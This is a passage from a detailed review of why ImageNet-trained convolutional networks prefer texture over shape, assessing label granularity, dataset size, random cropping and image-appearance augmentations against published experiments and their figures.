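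By this method, the photographs of an average class contained only 3.4 of the 56 textures. The networks were also up to 66 percentage points more accurate on photographs with their class's most common texture than on the rest. But this comparison is partly circular. Suppose a network mistakes a cat for a window screen because of the cat's outline. Its probabilities then resemble the ones it gives to grids, so the method records a grid texture even if there is no grid in the photograph. Misclassified photographs will therefore tend to be recorded as having unusual textures, whatever caused the error. The same problem affects the finding that more than 90% of photographs in a set chosen to mislead classifiers had a texture that did not fit their label. The tests on pictures of known textures are better evidence. They show that ImageNet-trained networks associate particular textures with particular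 classes, but they don't measure how much those associations determine the classification of an ordinary photograph.

### Whether narrow labels force attention to fur

ImageNet has 120 classes of dog, and Hermann and colleagues point out that a network must use texture to correctly label dogs of similar shape. If such narrow labels help cause texture bias, training on the same images with broader labels would produce less of it.

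The loss function shows how strong the effect might be. Suppose a network recognises every dog by its outline but cannot tell one breed from another. If the label were "dog", the network could give it a probability close to 1, and the loss would be close to 0. If the labels were 120 equally common breeds, it could do no better than give each a probability of 1/120. Its loss would then be −ln(1/120), or about 4.8, on every picture of a dog, and any feature that separates the breeds would lower it.

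That figure overstates the pressure towards texture, because breeds also differ in shape, as dachshunds and greyhounds do. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* describes such narrow categories as depending on both fine-grained shape and surface appearance. Dogs are also only 12% of the classes. A network could in principle use fur for dogs and outlines for trucks, so the argument holds only if features learned for dogs affect how the network classifies everything else.

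The silhouette experiment by Baker, Lu and colleagues fits the hypothesis, since VGG-19 favoured shape much more often for manufactured objects than for animals. But animals also have distinctive coats, and their outlines change as they move, so the same difference might appear in a network trained with broad labels.

Testing the hypothesis properly requires changing the labels but keeping the photographs. Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) did this on a small scale in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*. They took ImageNet photographs from 30 basic-level categories, which have everyday names such as banana, and grouped them into ten broader, or superordinate, categories such as mammal, fruit and vehicle. They trained the same small CNN in four ways: on the basic labels only, on the broad labels only, on basic then broad labels, and on broad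 then basic labels. They tested each network on cue-conflict images and took its answer to be the category whose average internal response was most similar to its response to the image.

When the networks chose among the 30 basic categories, the one trained on broad and then basic labels had a shape bias of 59%, and the one trained in the opposite order had 55%. The two networks trained on only one level of labels scored lower and didn't prefer shape. None of the four preferred shape when choosing among the ten broad groups.

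This pattern does not fit well with the hypothesis that broader labels reduce texture bias. If they did, the network trained only on the ten broad groups should have scored highest, but it fell behind the best network about as clearly as the one trained only on basic labels did. This is probably because members of a broad group have little shape in common. Lions and orangutans have very different outlines, but both have fur, so texture may be the more useful cue for "mammal". Broadening labels might therefore favour shape when it merges dog breeds into "dog", but favour texture again when it merges dogs with other mammals.

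The benefit of using both levels may also not depend on what the labels mean. Ahn and colleagues trained another network on random groups, such as one containing flutes, lemons and lions, before training it on the basic labels. It sometimes handled distorted images about as well as the network that had learned the real groups first. However, their networks had only about 1 million weights, compared with some 23 million in a ResNet-50. More importantly, none of them learned labels as narrow as dog breeds, so the experiment did not test the hypothesis about going from breeds to "dog".

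Ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 basic-level categories, comes closer to testing that step because a network trained on it does not have to separate breeds. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) used it in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* to test a training schedule modelled on how infants' sight develops. For comparison, they trained a ResNet-50 on ecoset in the usual way, and it had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. In another analysis, which followed an ordinary ResNet-50 through training, shape bias averaged about 43%, which is also below 50%.

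A ResNet-50 can therefore acquire a texture bias without learning narrow labels, so the strongest form of the dog-breed argument is wrong. Narrow labels may still make the bias worse. The ecoset network scored 12 to 15 points higher than the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s of Geirhos and Hermann and their colleagues, and its broader labels could explain some of the gap. But ecoset also contains different photographs, and the laboratories used different training setups, which can change a ResNet-50's score by several points. A cleaner experiment would train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet twice, once with the original labels and once with the breeds merged into "dog" and other narrow classes merged in the same way. Hermann and colleagues instead tested the hypothesis by removing the labels altogether, which also changes the training objective.

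Ecoset is consistent with the claim about the photographs, because texture is a good predictor of its basic-level labels too. Its cats have fur and its cars have shiny paint, just as in ImageNet. Texture also helps distinguish basic-level categories that have almost the same shape, such as horses and zebras.

### Whether more photographs reduce the bias

If texture bias comes from the link between textures and labels, adding more photographs of the same kind should make little difference, because the link will be just as strong in the new ones. The ecoset results fit this prediction. Lu and colleagues also trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on a reduced version of ecoset with 280,000 images, and it scored 32%. Training on the full set, which has more than five times as many images, raised the score by only two points.

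In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models, with training sets ranging from ImageNet's 1.3 million images to 940 million. They tested the models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including cue-conflict images, sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. Larger training sets had the biggest effect on accuracy across these tests. A ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images averaged 67.7%, compared with 55.9% for the standard one. Several kinds of model, including vision transformers, also had a higher shape bias than ordinary CNNs, but none reached the human level. The statistical analysis estimated the effect of dataset size on accuracy and on how closely the models' errors matched people's, but not on shape bias.

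Even for accuracy, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of images, because the larger datasets differ from ImageNet in other ways. Some of the transformers were first trained on 14 million images with about 21,000 classes. Noisy Student used 300 million images with labels generated by another network, and CLIP learned from text instead of class labels. Large web collections are also more varied, and Geirhos and colleagues think CLIP's training data probably included more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than ImageNet does. The architectures also differ, since CLIP is a vision transformer and Noisy Student is a very large CNN. The two ResNet-50s share an architecture, but their training images and labels still differ in kind as well as in number. In the statistical analysis, how much a larger dataset improved accuracy also depended on whether the model was a transformer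 or a CNN.

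## The case that random cropping is the cause

Each time a photograph comes up in ImageNet training, the training program crops a new, randomly placed rectangle from it, so the network rarely receives the whole image. The rectangle covers between 8% and 100% of the image, with every share equally likely, and its ratio of width to height lies between 3/4 and 4/3. The program then resizes the rectangle to 224 by 224 pixels, which slightly distorts it if it isn't square. Over 90 passes through the training set, the network receives 90 different crops of each photograph, all with the same label.

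In *Exploring the Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier version of the paper by Hermann and colleagues, Hermann and Kornblith proposed that these crops favour texture. When an object is large and central, each crop shows a different part of its outline, and many crops miss most of it. But nearly every crop of a cat contains fur. This makes shape a less reliable guide to the label than texture, so the network learns to depend on texture. This would help explain why networks follow texture even though large-scale shape is also enough to identify most ImageNet photographs.

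### How often a crop cuts the outline

To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose the photograph is a square with sides of length 1 and all crops are square. A centred object spans 70% of the photograph's width and height, from 0.15 to 0.85 in each direction. A crop with side s has area s², and its left edge can be anywhere from 0 to 1 − s.

- If s is below 0.7 (an area below 49%), the crop is too small to contain the object.
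- If s is above 0.85 (an area above 72.25%), the crop always contains the object, because it has less than 0.15 of room to move.
- In between, the left edge must fall between 0.85 − s and 0.15. That is a stretch of length s − 0.7, out of the 1 − s available. The same applies to the top edge, so the probability that the crop contains the object is ((s − 0.7) / (1 − s))². For s = 0.8, this is (0.1 / 0.2)², or 25%.

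The next step is to average these probabilities over all crop areas, for the standard minimum area of 8% and for a minimum of 64%:

| Crop area | Share of standard crops | Of these, contain the object | Share with a 64% minimum | Of these, contain the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 49% | 44.6% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 49% to 72.25% | 25.3% | 24% | 22.9% | 55% |
| Above 72.25% | 30.2% | 100% | 77.1% | 100% |

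About 36% of standard crops contain the whole object (30.2% plus 24% of 25.3%). With the higher minimum, about 90% do (77.1% plus 55% of 22.9%). But every crop in the illustration includes some of the object's surface, because even the smallest has a side of 0.28 and extends past the 0.15 margin when it lies in a corner.

Objects in real photographs tend to be smaller than in the illustration, where the box covers 49% of the image. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which re-examines ImageNet's labels, tight boxes around the objects cover 33% of the image on average. A centred square covering 33% of the image would fit inside about 49% of standard crops. But crops cut an object more often when it is off to one side, and the 33% average includes secondary objects.

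*Re-labeling ImageNet* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared random crops with the positions of objects, using 100 crops from each of the 50,000 validation photographs. 8% of the crops missed the labelled object entirely, although in training such a crop would still carry the object's label. Only 23.5% overlapped the object closely, meaning that the crop and the object's box shared more than half of the area they covered together. Some of the other 76.5% may still have contained the whole object, because the measure also penalises background. Even the complete photograph in the illustration would score only 49%.

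A crop that shows part of an object can also make one class look like another. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) give the example of a small crop of a car that shows little more than a wheel. The crop is still labeled "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars, and its accuracy on ImageNet's separate wheel class falls. Their work follows up a 2022 finding by Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun that strong random cropping raises average accuracy but lowers accuracy on some classes by up to 20%.

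Part of that harm comes from ambiguous labels. When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any label that human annotators had judged correct for a photograph, the average loss for the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5% to 1%. The wheel example supports the idea that crops teach networks to recognise objects from fragments, but a wheel is a small shape, not a texture. Cropping would explain texture bias only if most fragments also contained more of an object's surface than of its distinctive parts. That is plausible for a cat, since fur covers nearly all of it, but less so for a bicycle.

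### Random crops against centre crops

Hermann and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training four networks on ImageNet with random crops and again with centre crops, which take the same central region of a photograph every time. In each cell of the table, the figure for random crops comes first.

| Network | Shape match | Texture match | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16.4% → 19.3% | 41.8% → 32.1% | 28.2% → 37.5% | 56.4% → 50.7% |
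| VGG16 | 7.6% → 10.7% | 60.1% → 57.1% | 11.2% → 15.8% | 71.8% → 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.7% → 16.3% | 48.4% → 41.1% | 19.5% → 28.4% | 76.6% → 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 15.1% → 19.8% | 50.2% → 51.2% | 23.1% → 27.9% | 80.3% → 77.3% |

Shape bias rose by 5 to 9 points in every network. Shape match rose too, so the networks became better at identifying the shape. The rotation-trained network's higher shape bias, by contrast, came almost entirely from matching fewer textures. The clearest case is Inception-ResNet v2, a very deep CNN, because its texture match also rose slightly. AlexNet's result is more mixed. If its shape match had stayed at 16.4%, the fall in texture match alone would have raised its shape bias to 33.8%, accounting for more than half of the increase.

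The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 2019 version of the paper used a different ResNet-50 implementation, whose shape bias rose only from 21.7% to 25.9%, less than half the rise in the table.

All four networks still had a clear texture bias when trained on centre crops. The ResNet-50 matched the texture two and a half times as often as the shape. Its shape score rose by 8.9 points, closing less than an eighth of the original gap to the human score of 95.9%. Random cropping therefore makes the bias stronger, but most of the bias must come from something else.

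The measured strength of the bias also depends on the test. Kim and colleagues found that a baseline ResNet-50, trained with only random cropping, had a texture preference of 77% on cue-conflict images but 49% on their own test. Their test uses separate pictures of shapes and textures chosen to be easy to recognise. They did not report a centre-crop version, so their results do not show whether cropping changes the balance between shape and texture.

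If random cropping increases texture bias by cutting off objects' outlines, milder crops should increase it less. Hermann and colleagues raised the minimum crop area for a ResNet-50 from 8% to 16%, 32%, 48% and 64%, without changing the aspect ratio or the other augmentation. Shape bias rose as the minimum area increased, while top-1 accuracy fell. In the illustration above, the share of crops containing the whole object would go from 36% to 40%, 49%, 64% and 90%. The networks still trained on randomly placed crops at every setting, so the effect does not depend on removing random cropping altogether.

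The loss of accuracy may be partly avoidable. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, trained the smaller ResNet-18 with crops from the full range of 8% to 100% of the image area, but drew large crops more often. Top-1 accuracy was 70.1% with the usual uniform distribution, where the average crop area is 54%. It was 70.2% when the average was about 69%, and 69.3% when the average was about 92%. They did not measure shape bias, but their results suggest that a network could be trained on many more complete outlines with little loss of accuracy, as long as some of the crops were small.

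Hermann and colleagues also tracked Inception-ResNet v2 during training. Texture match peaked after 8 passes through the data with random crops and 6 with centre crops, while shape match peaked after 50 and 48 passes respectively. The figures in the table come from the point where each network was most accurate on ImageNet, which was after 122 passes with random crops and 58 with centre crops. The centre-crop network was therefore measured much closer to its peak in shape match, which may exaggerate the difference between the networks. Timing cannot explain the whole difference, though, because the centre-crop network had higher shape match and shape bias at every stage they evaluated.

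### Variety and object size

Replacing random crops with centre crops restores the outline, but it also makes the training pictures less varied, since the network sees the same view of each photograph in every pass, apart from left-right flips. The lower top-1 accuracy of the centre-crop networks suggests that they learned features that generalise less well. But a general loss of ability would probably lower shape match, which rose in all four networks.

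Hermann and colleagues' experiments with other augmentations help separate the effect of variety from the effect of losing the outline. They started with a ResNet-50 trained on centre crops without flips and added one augmentation at a time, applying it to about half of the pictures. One of these augmentations, Cutout, blanks out a random part of the picture.

| Augmentation | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | Top-1 accuracy |
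|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 15.2% | 45.1% | 69.7% |
| Cutout | 20.3% | 12.1% | 47.4% | 71.5% |
| Rotation by quarter turns | 19.1% | 11.3% | 47.9% | 70.7% |
| Colour distortion | 33.3% | 19.9% | 39.9% | 69.9% |

Cutout hides part of the object without enlarging the rest, and it lowered shape bias by about five points, as the cropping hypothesis predicts. Colour distortion also makes the pictures more varied but raised shape bias by eight points, so added variety does not favour texture in general. Rotation is harder to explain this way, because it lowered shape match the most while leaving the whole outline visible. An augmentation may favour texture whenever it changes the outline more than the surface, in which case cutting the outline would be just one way of making shape less reliable. Rotating a picture of a cat, for example, changes the outline a lot but leaves the fur looking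 much the same.

Random crops also change how large objects appear. Enlarging a small crop to 224 pixels enlarges the object in it, so networks train on larger objects than they meet in testing. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, calculated the size of this mismatch. For a square crop that covers a fraction σ² of a square photograph,

size in testing / size in training = σ × (256 / 224)

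The second factor comes from the usual test procedure, which shrinks the photograph to 256 pixels on its shorter side and keeps the central 224 by 224. For the smallest training crops, σ is 0.28, so the object appears about a third as large in testing as in training. On average, it appears about 0.80 times as large. The mismatch affects ordinary accuracy, since a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels scored 77.0% on test pictures of that size but 78.4% on 288-pixel pictures.

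A network trained on random crops might therefore miss the shape in a cue-conflict image partly because the object is smaller than the objects it was trained on. Training on centre crops would reduce that problem, and shape match would rise even if the missing parts of outlines had never mattered. But resizing changes the scale of the texture by the same factor, so it is unclear why shape would be affected more. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) predicted that shrinking the object would favour shape, because the textured area shrinks with the square of the object's size and the outline only in proportion to it. However, it reports a strong negative correlation between object size and texture preference, which would mean that smaller objects favour texture. The result suggests that size affects the score, though the direction of the effect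 remains doubtful. The cutout result shows that hiding part of an object can favour texture without any change of size, but not how much of the cropping effect comes from size.

Bouchacourt and colleagues trained networks that could help answer this, because they varied the position and the size of the crop separately:

| Crops used to train ResNet-18 | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed size, centred | 63.5% |
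| Random size, centred | 67.8% |
| Fixed size, random position | 67.9% |
| Random size, random position (standard) | 70.1% |

Training on crops of a fixed size at random positions gave two-thirds of the accuracy gain from standard cropping. These crops are 224 pixels wide and come from a photograph whose shorter side is 256 pixels. In the illustration, such a crop would have a side of 0.875, so it would always contain the whole object. If standard cropping favours texture because it cuts outlines and changes the object's size, a network trained on these crops should have nearly the same shape bias as one trained on centre crops, but if it does so because it varies the view, the network should score closer to the standard one. Bouchacourt and colleagues did not measure shape bias, but some models in the original texture-bias study were trained in a similar way.

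### Why older Caffe models scored higher

Geirhos and colleagues tested two versions of AlexNet. The one from Caffe, an older software library for training neural networks, had a shape bias of 42.9%, while the one from PyTorch, a newer library, had a shape bias of 25.3%. VGG16 also had a higher shape bias in its Caffe version (17.2%) than in its PyTorch version (9.2%). The PyTorch models were trained on the standard random crops, so milder cropping in Caffe could explain the difference.

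The surviving documentation supports this for AlexNet. Caffe's tutorial suggests resizing the photographs to 256 by 256 pixels before training, and the copy of the AlexNet training file that RafaRuiz (2018) posted on GitHub fixes the crop size at 227 by 227 pixels. Each crop therefore covers about 79% of the resized photograph, whereas a standard random crop covers 54% on average and sometimes as little as 8%. In the illustration, every Caffe crop would contain the whole object.

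The Caffe version of GoogLeNet, a network that scored 31.2% in the original study, was also trained with milder augmentation. BAIR/BVLC, the Berkeley group that released this version, listed the lack of scale and aspect-ratio augmentation among the version's differences from the original GoogLeNet.

The Caffe AlexNet's higher shape bias did not come with lower accuracy. The model's readme, as distributed by Debian, lists a top-1 accuracy of 57.1%, slightly above the 56.4% of Hermann and colleagues' AlexNet trained with random crops. Varying the crop position may have provided most of the benefit of augmentation without cutting through many object outlines, much as in the fixed-size experiment with ResNet-18.

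However, cropping probably does not account for AlexNet's whole 17.6-point gap. When Hermann and colleagues replaced random crops with centre crops in the PyTorch version, its score rose by only 9.3 points, to 37.5%. Caffe's crops preserve no more of the outline than centre crops do, so they should not raise the score by much more. If the effect is similar in both libraries, milder cropping explains about half of the gap.

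The rest could come from other differences between the two versions. For example, resizing every photograph to a square changes the proportions of objects. The Caffe readme also lists changes to the colour augmentation and starting weights, and the two AlexNets differ somewhat in their layers. Training the PyTorch AlexNet with Caffe's crops and no other changes would give a direct estimate of how much cropping contributes.

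## The case that uniform image appearance is the cause

Hermann and colleagues suggested that networks might follow texture, while people follow shape, because of how textures such as fur appear in the training photographs. The link between fur and the label "cat" cannot explain the difference by itself, since cats have fur outside ImageNet too. Most photographs in the large datasets show well-lit scenes, whereas people also see cats at dusk, in glare and in deep shade. Photographers also tend to discard blurred pictures, while much of what people see is moving, out of focus or off to the side. In poor conditions, fur often turns into a plain grey patch before the outline disappears. On this view, texture is a more dependable cue in the training photographs than in ordinary seeing, and a network trained on pictures with a more varied appearance should rely on it less.

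*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila, 2024) gives indirect evidence that lighting is uniform across ImageNet. Golpayegani and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes 39 times, each time adding copies of the photographs altered in one way. They tested the networks on the 17 sets of altered pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used in 2021. Darkened copies raised accuracy the most, and brightened copies came eighth. Golpayegani and colleagues conclude that most ImageNet photographs fall within the same range of lighting. But they did not measure the light in the photographs, and darkened copies may have helped partly because some of the test pictures have low contrast.

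If uniform image appearance causes texture bias, adding more ordinary photographs should not fix it. Consistent with this, Gavrikov and Keuper report that a ResNet-50 also trained on 100 million Flickr photographs had a shape bias of 21%, the same as the standard network, although its training objective also differed.

### What each augmentation does to texture and outline

Hermann and colleagues tested the idea with six augmentations, each of which altered a random half of the pictures in every batch.

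- **Colour distortion** randomly changes a picture's colours and turns some pictures grey. A cat may come out green, but its outline and the pattern of its stripes stay where they were.
- **Gaussian blur** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, within a window about 22 pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture. Single hairs merge into one another, while a large outline softens but remains visible.
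- **Gaussian noise** adds a separate random number to each pixel value, which hides faint, fine patterns more than long contours.
- **Sobel filtering** keeps only the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. This removes colour and even shading but preserves edges, including those of individual hairs, so much of the texture survives.
- **Rotation** by quarter turns and **cutout**, both described earlier, leave whatever surface remains in view as clear as before.

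Noise affects fur more than outlines because a network can average over more pixels along an outline than within a single hair. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average of n pixels has noise of σ/√n. Combining 100 pixels along the edge of a cat therefore reduces the noise by a factor of 10, while combining the 20 pixels in a hair 2 pixels wide and 10 pixels long reduces it by a factor of about 4.5. Averaging the brightness of many hairs does not help, because the hairs do not line up and their pattern averages out along with the noise.

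If texture bias arises because surfaces look consistent across images, then colour distortion, blur and noise should increase shape bias, and rotation and cutout should have little effect. The prediction for Sobel filtering is less clear.

### The augmentations one at a time

Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each augmentation, using the standard random crops and 90 passes through the data.

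| Augmentation | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 25.2% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| Sobel filtering | 24.8% | 12.8% | 38.9% | 71.2% |
| Cutout | 21.4% | 12.3% | 45.2% | 76.9% |
| Rotation | 19.4% | 10.8% | 45.1% | 75.7% |

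These results fit the prediction well. Blur, colour distortion and noise raised the score by 6 to 11 points, while rotation and cutout changed it by less than two. The networks also became better at identifying shapes. With noise, for example, the fall in texture matches alone would have produced only about a third of the increase, raising the score to 23.2%. With Sobel filtering, however, about two-thirds of the smaller gain came from matching fewer textures, and accuracy fell by more than five points.

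The ranking fits poorly with the argument about lighting. Colour distortion is the closest of the six to a change of lighting, but it raised the score only about half as much as noise did. Noise does occur in dim light, both in cameras and in the eye, but it isn't the most obvious thing missing from a collection of well-lit photographs. The experiment therefore supports the claim about lighting less well than the broader claim that a network relies less on texture when anything in its training makes surface detail unreliable.

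In their supplementary experiments, Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with centre crops and reported stronger effects than with random crops. This is true of colour distortion, as described earlier, and of noise, which raised shape bias from 25.2% to 42.2%. But blur added only 4.4 points, less than with random crops, and Sobel filtering added nothing to shape bias while reducing accuracy from 69.7% to 52.4%. Small differences deserve caution, because these networks trained without left-right flips, and an otherwise similar network trained with flips had a shape bias of 28.4% instead of 25.2%.

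With noise and centre crops, the ResNet-50 still matched the texture more often (31.7%) than the shape (23.2%). No single augmentation in these experiments removed the bias.

### The augmentations combined

Hermann and colleagues then added changes to the same ResNet-50 training one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. They also tested each network on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes.

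| Change added | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | Top-1, photographs | Top-1, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Minimum crop of 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
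| Stronger augmentation | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Colour distortion raised shape bias by 6.3 points without lowering accuracy. It also produced by far the largest gain on sketches, perhaps because a network trained on grey and recoloured pictures is better at recognising drawings without natural colour.

Blur apparently added another 4.9 points, but that row may contain an error. Its shape bias, shape match and texture match are identical to those of the network trained with noise alone in the previous table. The two networks differ in accuracy, so they are unlikely to match exactly on all three figures. The published proceedings contain the same repetition. If the figures are wrong, the separate contributions of blur and noise are unknown, but together they still account for the 10.3-point rise from 25.8% to 36.1%.

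The next change raised the minimum crop area from 8% to 64% of the photograph and added 12.6 points, more than any other step. Stronger augmentation, which applied each alteration to three-quarters of the pictures instead of half, brought the network past 50%, so it followed shape more often than texture. Finally, training for 270 passes instead of 90 added seven points.

Of the 1,200 cue-conflict images, the network assigned about 460 to the shape's class, up from about 140, and about 280 to the texture's class, down from about 580. The number that matched neither cue hardly changed, from 480 to 460, so the increase did not come simply from the network failing to recognise textures.

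Accuracy on other tests of shape did not rise as steadily. In the last two steps, shape bias rose by 13.5 points while accuracy on sketches fell slightly. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of random paintings rose from 7.7% at the start to 14.5% after the crop step, but only to 14.9% by the end. The final network's top five guesses included the right class for 28.4% of the repainted pictures, compared with 79.0% for the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on such pictures. Augmentation changed which cue the network followed when shape and texture conflicted more than it improved recognition of objects without their normal textures.

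### Why the steps do not measure separate causes

The size of each step in the table depends on the changes made before it, so the 12.6 points for cropping can't be read as the share of the bias due to cropping, and the same applies to the other steps. Noise raised the score by 11.2 points when it was the only change, but by 5.4 points after colour distortion and blur.

Four of the networks already described illustrate the problem more clearly:

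| | No noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 30.7% |
| Centre crops, no flips | 25.2% | 42.2% |

If we start from the top left and add noise first, noise is credited with 11.2 points and the change of crops with 11.5. If we change the crops first, that change is credited with only 5.7 points and noise with 17.0. The total is 22.7 points either way, but neither order gives the true share of each change, because nearly six of the points appear only when the two changes occur together.

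The effects of the augmentations are only roughly additive, although Hermann and colleagues describe them as additive. Colour distortion, blur and noise raised shape bias by 6.3, 5.7 and 11.2 points separately, a total of 23.2, but by only 16.6 together. Their effects probably overlap because all three make the same surfaces less reliable as cues. Noise and larger crops, by contrast, seem to reinforce each other. A plausible reason is that noise weakens the texture cue, but the network can use the outline instead only if the crop has not removed it.

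With standard crops, the three appearance changes together brought the score only to 36.1%, which is still a clear texture bias. Hermann and colleagues did not combine the stronger augmentation and longer training with standard crops, so their experiment doesn't show whether changes in appearance alone could raise a network's score above 50%. Their closest test was another ResNet-50, which was trained on labels with colour distortion, blur and random crops for far longer than usual and scored 40.4%.

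### What a higher shape bias costs in accuracy

From the first row to the last, the combined experiment raised shape bias by 42.7 points and lowered top-1 accuracy by 5.5. Colour distortion, blur and noise together raised shape bias by 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.7, while the remaining steps raised shape bias by 26.1 and lowered accuracy by 4.8. Half of that 4.8-point loss came with the larger crops, which reduce accuracy by making the training pictures less varied, an effect that may have little to do with texture.

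Gavrikov and Keuper found a similar trade-off across their 48 ResNet-50 models. The higher a model's shape bias was, the lower its accuracy on ordinary photographs tended to be. Some of the models show the range:

| Training | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| timm A3 recipe | 13% | 77.6% |
| torchvision V2 recipe | 17% | 80.3% |
| Standard | 21% | 76.2% |
| AugMix | 30% | 77.5% |
| DeepAugment | 39% | 76.7% |
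| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% |
| Strong adversarial training | 69% | 56.1% |
| Repainted photographs only | 81% | 60.2% |

The first two rows are recipes that software developers tuned for accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, both use MixUp, which blends two photographs, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. The A3 recipe also uses RandAugment, which applies random alterations, some of which change colours. Its pictures should vary more in appearance than those in standard training, but its shape bias is the lowest in the study. CutMix may cancel the benefit by cutting through outlines, but the result shows that adding some variation in appearance does not guarantee a higher shape bias.

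The evidence for a trade-off also depends heavily on adversarial training, which changes each picture's pixels slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's loss, and then trains the network on the result. Allowing larger changes raised shape bias from 21% to 69% and lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1%. But Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training did not make networks better at recognising separate pictures of shapes, so these results do not show that learning to use shape lowers accuracy.

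The model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix looks like an exception to the decline in accuracy, although Gavrikov and Keuper describe the decline as having no significant outliers. DeepAugment distorts photographs by passing them through altered image-processing networks, and AugMix blends several altered copies of the same picture. The model trained with both gave a small majority of shape answers and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. *Robustmix* (2023) reports another exception, a method that mixes photographs in a way that discourages reliance on fine detail. It raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19% to 37% with no loss of accuracy. Ordinary MixUp reached only about 23%, so blending photographs was not enough. A network's shape bias can therefore rise from 20% to about 50% without making it noticeably worse at classifying photographs, but it is uncertain whether shape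 bias can go much higher without doing so.

There is a good reason to expect some cost eventually. ImageNet's test photographs look like its training photographs, so texture is still a dependable cue in the test, and a network that ignores it gives up useful evidence. Two experiments support this explanation:

- *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) found that training networks to prefer shape did not improve accuracy, and neither did training them to prefer texture. Training them to use both did.
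- *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) compared networks trained on photographs cut into squares and shuffled with networks trained on style-transferred ones. The first group was more accurate on intact photographs, which suggests that losing the usual texture does more harm than losing the arrangement of parts. But style transfer also changes colours and small contours, so texture may not account for the whole difference.

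The trade-off may also arise partly because the cue-conflict test forces a choice between shape and texture. Kim and colleagues tested the two cues on separate pictures, scoring each picture as 1 divided by the correct class's rank among all 1,000 classes and averaging the results. The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56 on shapes and 0.57 on textures. A network trained with A1, a more accurate timm recipe, scored 0.83 on shapes and 0.67 on textures. Across the recipes and other training methods, more accurate networks tended to recognise both cues better, even though they leaned more towards texture on cue-conflict images.

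These findings are compatible. A network may recognise shapes very well on their own and still classify by texture when shape and texture conflict, because texture was slightly more useful in training. In that case, accuracy trades off against a preference for shape rather than the ability to recognise it.

### Whether a remedy reveals the cause

Hermann and colleagues conclude from their results that the statistics of the training data matter more than architecture or objective. The experiment's design can support this, because adding colour distortion, blur and noise nearly doubled the shape bias while the architecture, labels, loss function and underlying photographs stayed the same. If any extra variety or difficulty were enough, rotation and cutout should have had a similar effect, but they did not.

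One anonymous reviewer of the paper by Hermann and colleagues went further, arguing that if simple augmentations make a network prefer shape but reduce its ImageNet accuracy, ImageNet may be a poor dataset for learning to recognise objects, because it rewards texture and other cues that do not require finding the object. Another reviewer thought the paper claimed too much. The submitted abstract attributed the differences between people and networks to the data and not to their "internal workings", although the paper's experiments showed that the training objective also affects shape bias. The published abstract says only that the differences may not come primarily from internal workings.

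The objection to the causal reading is that an augmentation can reduce texture bias even if the lack of it did not cause the bias. Training on photographs repainted by style transfer raises shape bias further than any naturalistic augmentation has, and *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) also found that style transfer gave a ResNet-50 the highest shape bias of the augmentations it compared. But people learn to see without repainted photographs, so the lack of them can hardly explain why networks differ from people. Colour distortion and noise could likewise reduce a bias that has another cause.

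Shape bias can also rise without any change to the images. In a supplementary experiment, Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 16 broad ImageNet classes with different learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. Higher rates gave higher shape match and shape bias. Accuracy depended mainly on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, so networks with similar accuracy could differ in shape bias. Hermann and Kornblith called these differences vast in the earlier version of the paper. A possible explanation is that large steps make training noisier, much as adding noise to the images does. If so, image noise may raise shape bias through its effect on learning rather than by making up for a lack of dim or blurred scenes in ImageNet.

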